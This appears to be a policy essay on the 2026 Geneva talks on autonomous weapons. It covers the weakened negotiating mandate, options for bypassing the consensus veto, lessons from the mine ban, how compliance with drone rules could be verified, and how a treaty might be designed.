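1. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded every operative part of Schialer's proposal. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
2. On Friday afternoon a draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
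3. During the night this shrank to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.
5. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

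Løvold favours a treaty, these sessions were private, and the final document does not name the objectors. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weakened outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, both of which had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier.

### What the expert group must deliver by 2028

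The group must produce, by consensus, a document that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group will recommend the document's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session opens on 1 March 2027.

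Supporters of a treaty called the outcome of the Geneva talks the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Compared with earlier mandates, the new one does show progress, though each change has taken about two or three years. Under the 2021 mandate, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Under the next, it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). It now has to write the instrument itself.

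Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters less than losing "prohibitions and restrictions". A group that "elaborates" a text can still write a good one, but this group is no longer instructed to prohibit anything, and any one member can block a prohibition. The group's text had already been weakened in a similar way, on a smaller scale, over the summer. The July draft contained several prohibitions, which ICRC (2026) urged states to keep, but the version adopted on 4 September mostly restated general principles and left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons.

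That September text still includes a useful request that states limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of an operation and, where feasible, make it possible to stop or disable a weapon. It describes an autonomous weapon much as the December 2025 draft does, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The description therefore doesn't cover a drone that finishes a pilot's attack on a chosen truck. The exception doesn't apply to a mine, because the person who lays it decides neither the specific target nor the timing.

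### Going around the veto

The CCW offers one way to start negotiations without facing a veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties. Sixty-six had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, though some might hesitate to sign a letter that defies the United States and Russia. Adopting a protocol would be harder. Article 8 says the conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim a veto again.

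A self-selected conference, like those that banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, can write voting rules that prevent this. It would also be quick. Governments took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing of the mine ban, and 22 months from Norway's first meeting to the signing of the cluster munitions treaty. The drawback is that a conference on autonomous drones would draw mostly on states that don't make them yet, whereas the mine ban attracted many countries that had used mines or had large numbers of them in the ground. Ukraine, which has the most experience of autonomous drones after Russia, has suspended the mine ban, which suggests it is unwilling to accept such legal limits during this war.

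The General Assembly is an option between the two. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it can convene a treaty conference and let a majority decide. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, so supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also launched the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt and no nuclear-armed state has joined. A UN mandate would address Egypt and Iran's complaint that the mine ban was negotiated outside the UN, but it would not bring in Russia or the United States.

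日本時事新聞 makes the best case, from Japan's position, for staying in the CCW. Russia, North Korea and the United States opposed the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol without them would bind Japan but not its neighbours. Japan therefore has a sound reason to want those states in the negotiations, but this is a poor reason for everyone to wait, because talks that include them have produced no new protocol on any weapon since 2003.

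States can also pursue both routes at once, as many did by joining both the 1996 protocol and the 1997 ban. Governments that want a ban could start drafting one elsewhere in 2027 while their diplomats attend ten days of meetings a year in Geneva. The prospect of a stricter treaty might make the holdouts more cooperative there, though in the 1990s it did not bring Russia or China closer to a ban. Before the conference, the campaign described a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States accepted one anyway, which suggests that many are not yet ready to leave Geneva.

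### Can the campaign repeat the success of the mine ban?

*Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Julia Macdonald, compared the campaign to ban autonomous weapons with those against landmines and cluster munitions, and suggested that it would struggle. Like them, it had a broad coalition of groups and some sympathetic governments. But it had no victims whose injuries could move the public, and governments were reluctant to give up weapons in advance when nobody could say exactly what they were or how useful they would be.

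In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, examining how campaigners presented each issue, who took part and which institution they worked through. They concluded that the newer campaign had copied a strategy designed for different kinds of weapons, since people can photograph and count landmines but not autonomy. They recommended a duty of human control, which Sauer still favours, and looking beyond the CCW. They also recommended basing the case on human dignity more than on machines' poor aim, which engineers may improve.

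Both studies compare the campaign only with successes, which limits what they can show about the causes of success. The effort in the CCW to restrict sensitive fuses on anti-vehicle mines failed, even though there were victims and a physical weapon that deminers could handle. Victims and a visible weapon are evidently not enough where opponents have a veto. This failure supports Rosert and Sauer's advice about the choice of forum more than it supports the emphasis on victims.

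Campaigners reply that waiting for victims defeats the purpose, and, like the ICRC, cite the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers. They have also moved some way towards their critics. Stop Killer Robots now wants both rules on meaningful human control and a ban on weapons that target people, and says that the choice of forum matters less than starting. Its August paper argues that states should proceed without the opponents, saying that those that still value international law "must undertake it nevertheless".

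The weapons now in use have eased some obstacles and worsened others. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia give the campaign named victims, but three deaths, with some doubt about what the software did, will not move governments as the mine casualties of the 1990s did. Defining the weapons has become easier, since the expert group agreed on a description by consensus. Military value is a bigger obstacle than it was in 2017, because armies in Ukraine now rely on drones that can finish an attack despite jamming. Campaigners therefore have a better chance of winning a narrow ban on weapons that hunt people than a ban on autonomy as such.

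### Why a drone is harder to check than a mine

A deminer who uncovers a pressure plate knows how the weapon works, but a drone's hardware may not show whether the pilot or the software chooses the target. A drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer could have one setting in which the pilot marks a truck on the screen and the software follows it, and another in which the software picks the truck. The airframe and warhead are the same in both, and a soldier can change the setting in seconds. An inspector could count every drone in a depot without learning how the army means to use them, and technicians could load different software the next morning.

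The result of a drone strike doesn't show whether a pilot was watching either, and the person it hits has no way to know. A party to the mine ban breaks the treaty whenever it lays an anti-personnel mine, and injured people lead researchers to where it was laid. Human Rights Watch could investigate mine use in Izium by asking who had been hurt and where. A drone strike may be lawful, and asking the same questions about it would establish only that the drone had exploded.

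Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the expert group to preserve draft provisions requiring autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. These provisions would help only if someone keeps the records and someone else can see them. Negotiators could look for evidence in five places.

**Declared designs.** Each state could describe its weapons to a treaty secretariat, listing the sensors, the kinds of target the software recognises and whether the weapon can attack without an operator. Inspectors could compare a sample with the description. They could check the hardware, such as whether there is an antenna, much more easily than the code. A treaty could therefore require a lock in the firing circuit that opens only when a person sends a coded signal. But a technician with a soldering iron could bypass the lock, and an army that expects its signals to be jammed would have a strong reason to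 do so. The rule would also prohibit autonomous attacks on radars and tanks, which most proposals would allow.

**Test records.** The manufacturer and the defence ministry hold these. They could support a rule on error rates, though the amount of testing is considerable. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *e* that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

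(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *e* = 3/*n*.

Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without an error to show that software mistakes a civilian car for a tank less than once in 1,000 encounters. They would need another 3,000 after each significant update. A government could cheat by testing in clear weather on an empty range, or by fielding different software from the version it tested. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If investigators later recovered the software from a weapon, they could use the hash to detect a substitution, but not to tell whether the test conditions had been easy.

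In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record each engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered, and use cryptographic codes to make later tampering detectable. An army could keep the record secret and hand over only the code. If someone alleged a violation, the army would have to produce a record that matched the code. This would stop a government from rewriting a record after a scandal, but it would not stop an army from entering a false approval at the time or recording nothing. The record also could not show how carefully the operator had considered the decision.

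Jamming makes the problem worse, because a drone with no link can't transmit its log, and the explosion may destroy the copy on board. A record made before launch would survive, so a treaty should at least require drone teams to record who sent the drone, with which software, to what area, for how long and against what kind of target. The 1996 protocol already requires soldiers to map mines, often in worse conditions than a drone team faces.

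Wreckage is the hardest evidence for the attacker to suppress, because the victim's side usually holds it. The public knows about Zaporizhzhia only because investigators could examine the wreckage, where they found computers with unencrypted memory. Russia's engineers can encrypt the memory or put a small explosive charge beside the processor, and either would leave investigators with a generic circuit board. The side that holds a wreck could also plant code on it, so a neutral laboratory would need to copy the memory early and let both governments examine the copy.

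Investigators can still misread code that survives. Software that targets people has to recognise them, but so does software that breaks off an attack when people are nearby. A category called "person" in code recovered from a wreck therefore doesn't prove that the weapon was forbidden. An expert has to work out what the program does after it detects a person.

**Time and area limits.** A drone's battery limits how long it can fly, and anyone with a specimen can measure that limit. But the drone can lie in wait for much longer than it can fly. Suppose a drone has a 200 watt-hour battery and draws 400 watts in the air, which gives it half an hour of flight. If it uses half its charge to reach a road and make the attack, the other 100 watt-hours could power a 10-watt camera and computer for 10 hours. A 0.1-watt motion sensor that wakes the camera only when something moves could run for 1,000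 hours, or about six weeks. Inspectors who confirmed a limit on flight time from the battery would therefore learn almost nothing about how long the drone could wait in ambush.

Area limits exist mainly in software, and a soldier can redraw them before each launch. If the attacker declared the area beforehand, debris found well outside it is good evidence of a breach. Few armies will reveal where they intend to strike, but they could deposit an encrypted record of the area before the attack and decrypt it later.

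None of these checks would catch a careful cheat alone. Together they would force a cheat to falsify several records held by different people, and a defector, a captured laptop or an intact drone could expose the mismatch. This verification happens after the event. Investigators have a fair chance of proving that a weapon had no link to an operator, or that its program sought out people, but very little chance of proving that a pilot with a working link exercised too little judgement. A treaty that relied entirely on "meaningful human control" would therefore depend on the operator's judgement, which outsiders are least able to check.

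The mine ban, which has no inspectors either, shows that states will accept a treaty without reliable verification. But its members could give up mines without losing much militarily, even if others cheated. A government that gives up autonomous attacks while its enemy secretly keeps them could lose a battle, so it has more reason to insist on proof of compliance, which is also harder to get.

### Who has to obey, and when they can leave

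The mine treaties differ on whether a state remains bound when it fights an enemy that has not joined. The 1907 convention ceased to bind anyone in a war if one belligerent was not a party, while the 1997 ban applies whoever the enemy is. A CCW protocol would fall between the two. Under Article 7 of the CCW, parties remain bound towards one another when a non-party joins the war, but they are bound towards the non-party only if it agrees to apply the same rules.

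Suppose Estonia joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not. If Russia then attacked, Estonia could use the banned drones against Russian forces under terms like the CCW's, but not under terms like the mine ban's. Estonia would find a protocol with the CCW's terms much easier to join. But in the war Estonia most fears, that protocol would not protect civilians, who would have to rely on the general law of war.

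States could also make the rules binding only towards enemies who follow them, whether or not those enemies have joined the treaty. Many governments joined the 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare on condition that it would stop binding them towards an enemy who broke it, which made it a promise not to use these weapons first. This works tolerably for gas because soldiers can tell when it has been used against them. Verification is not good enough to support a similar promise about autonomous drones. Each side could accuse the other of switching to the forbidden setting, neither could disprove it, and the promise might soon collapse.

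I expect a treaty with two parts would work better. One part would be a narrow ban on using these weapons to hunt people, which would apply against every enemy. The other would set reciprocal limits on weapons aimed at equipment.

Armies would give up less under the ban than under the limits, and the safety of soldiers who have surrendered should not depend on which treaties their government has signed. Frontline states might still refuse the ban, as five of them have just done with the ban on mines.

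Some governments will want the treaty to take effect only after the major producers have joined. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and because some of them never ratified, it is still not in force thirty years later. A low threshold, such as the 40 ratifications required for the mine ban, would avoid giving the United States and Russia the same veto over a treaty outside the CCW that they already have within it.

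Withdrawal terms affect who joins a treaty and what happens in a war. A party can leave the CCW or one of its protocols on a year's notice, compared with six months for the mine ban, and both treaties have a rule against leaving in wartime. A longer notice period gives neighbours more warning, but it strengthens the incentive to leave early and may persuade a cautious government never to join. Forbidding withdrawal altogether would make governments more reluctant to join, and Ukraine's attempt to suspend the mine ban suggests that a state fighting for survival will look for another way to escape its obligations.

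A notice period before withdrawal is less useful for software than for mines. Finland and Poland have to build or buy mines after leaving the ban, which takes months and which other governments can observe. A state with 100,000 piloted drones could write and test the banned software before or during its notice period, then install it the day the treaty stopped applying.
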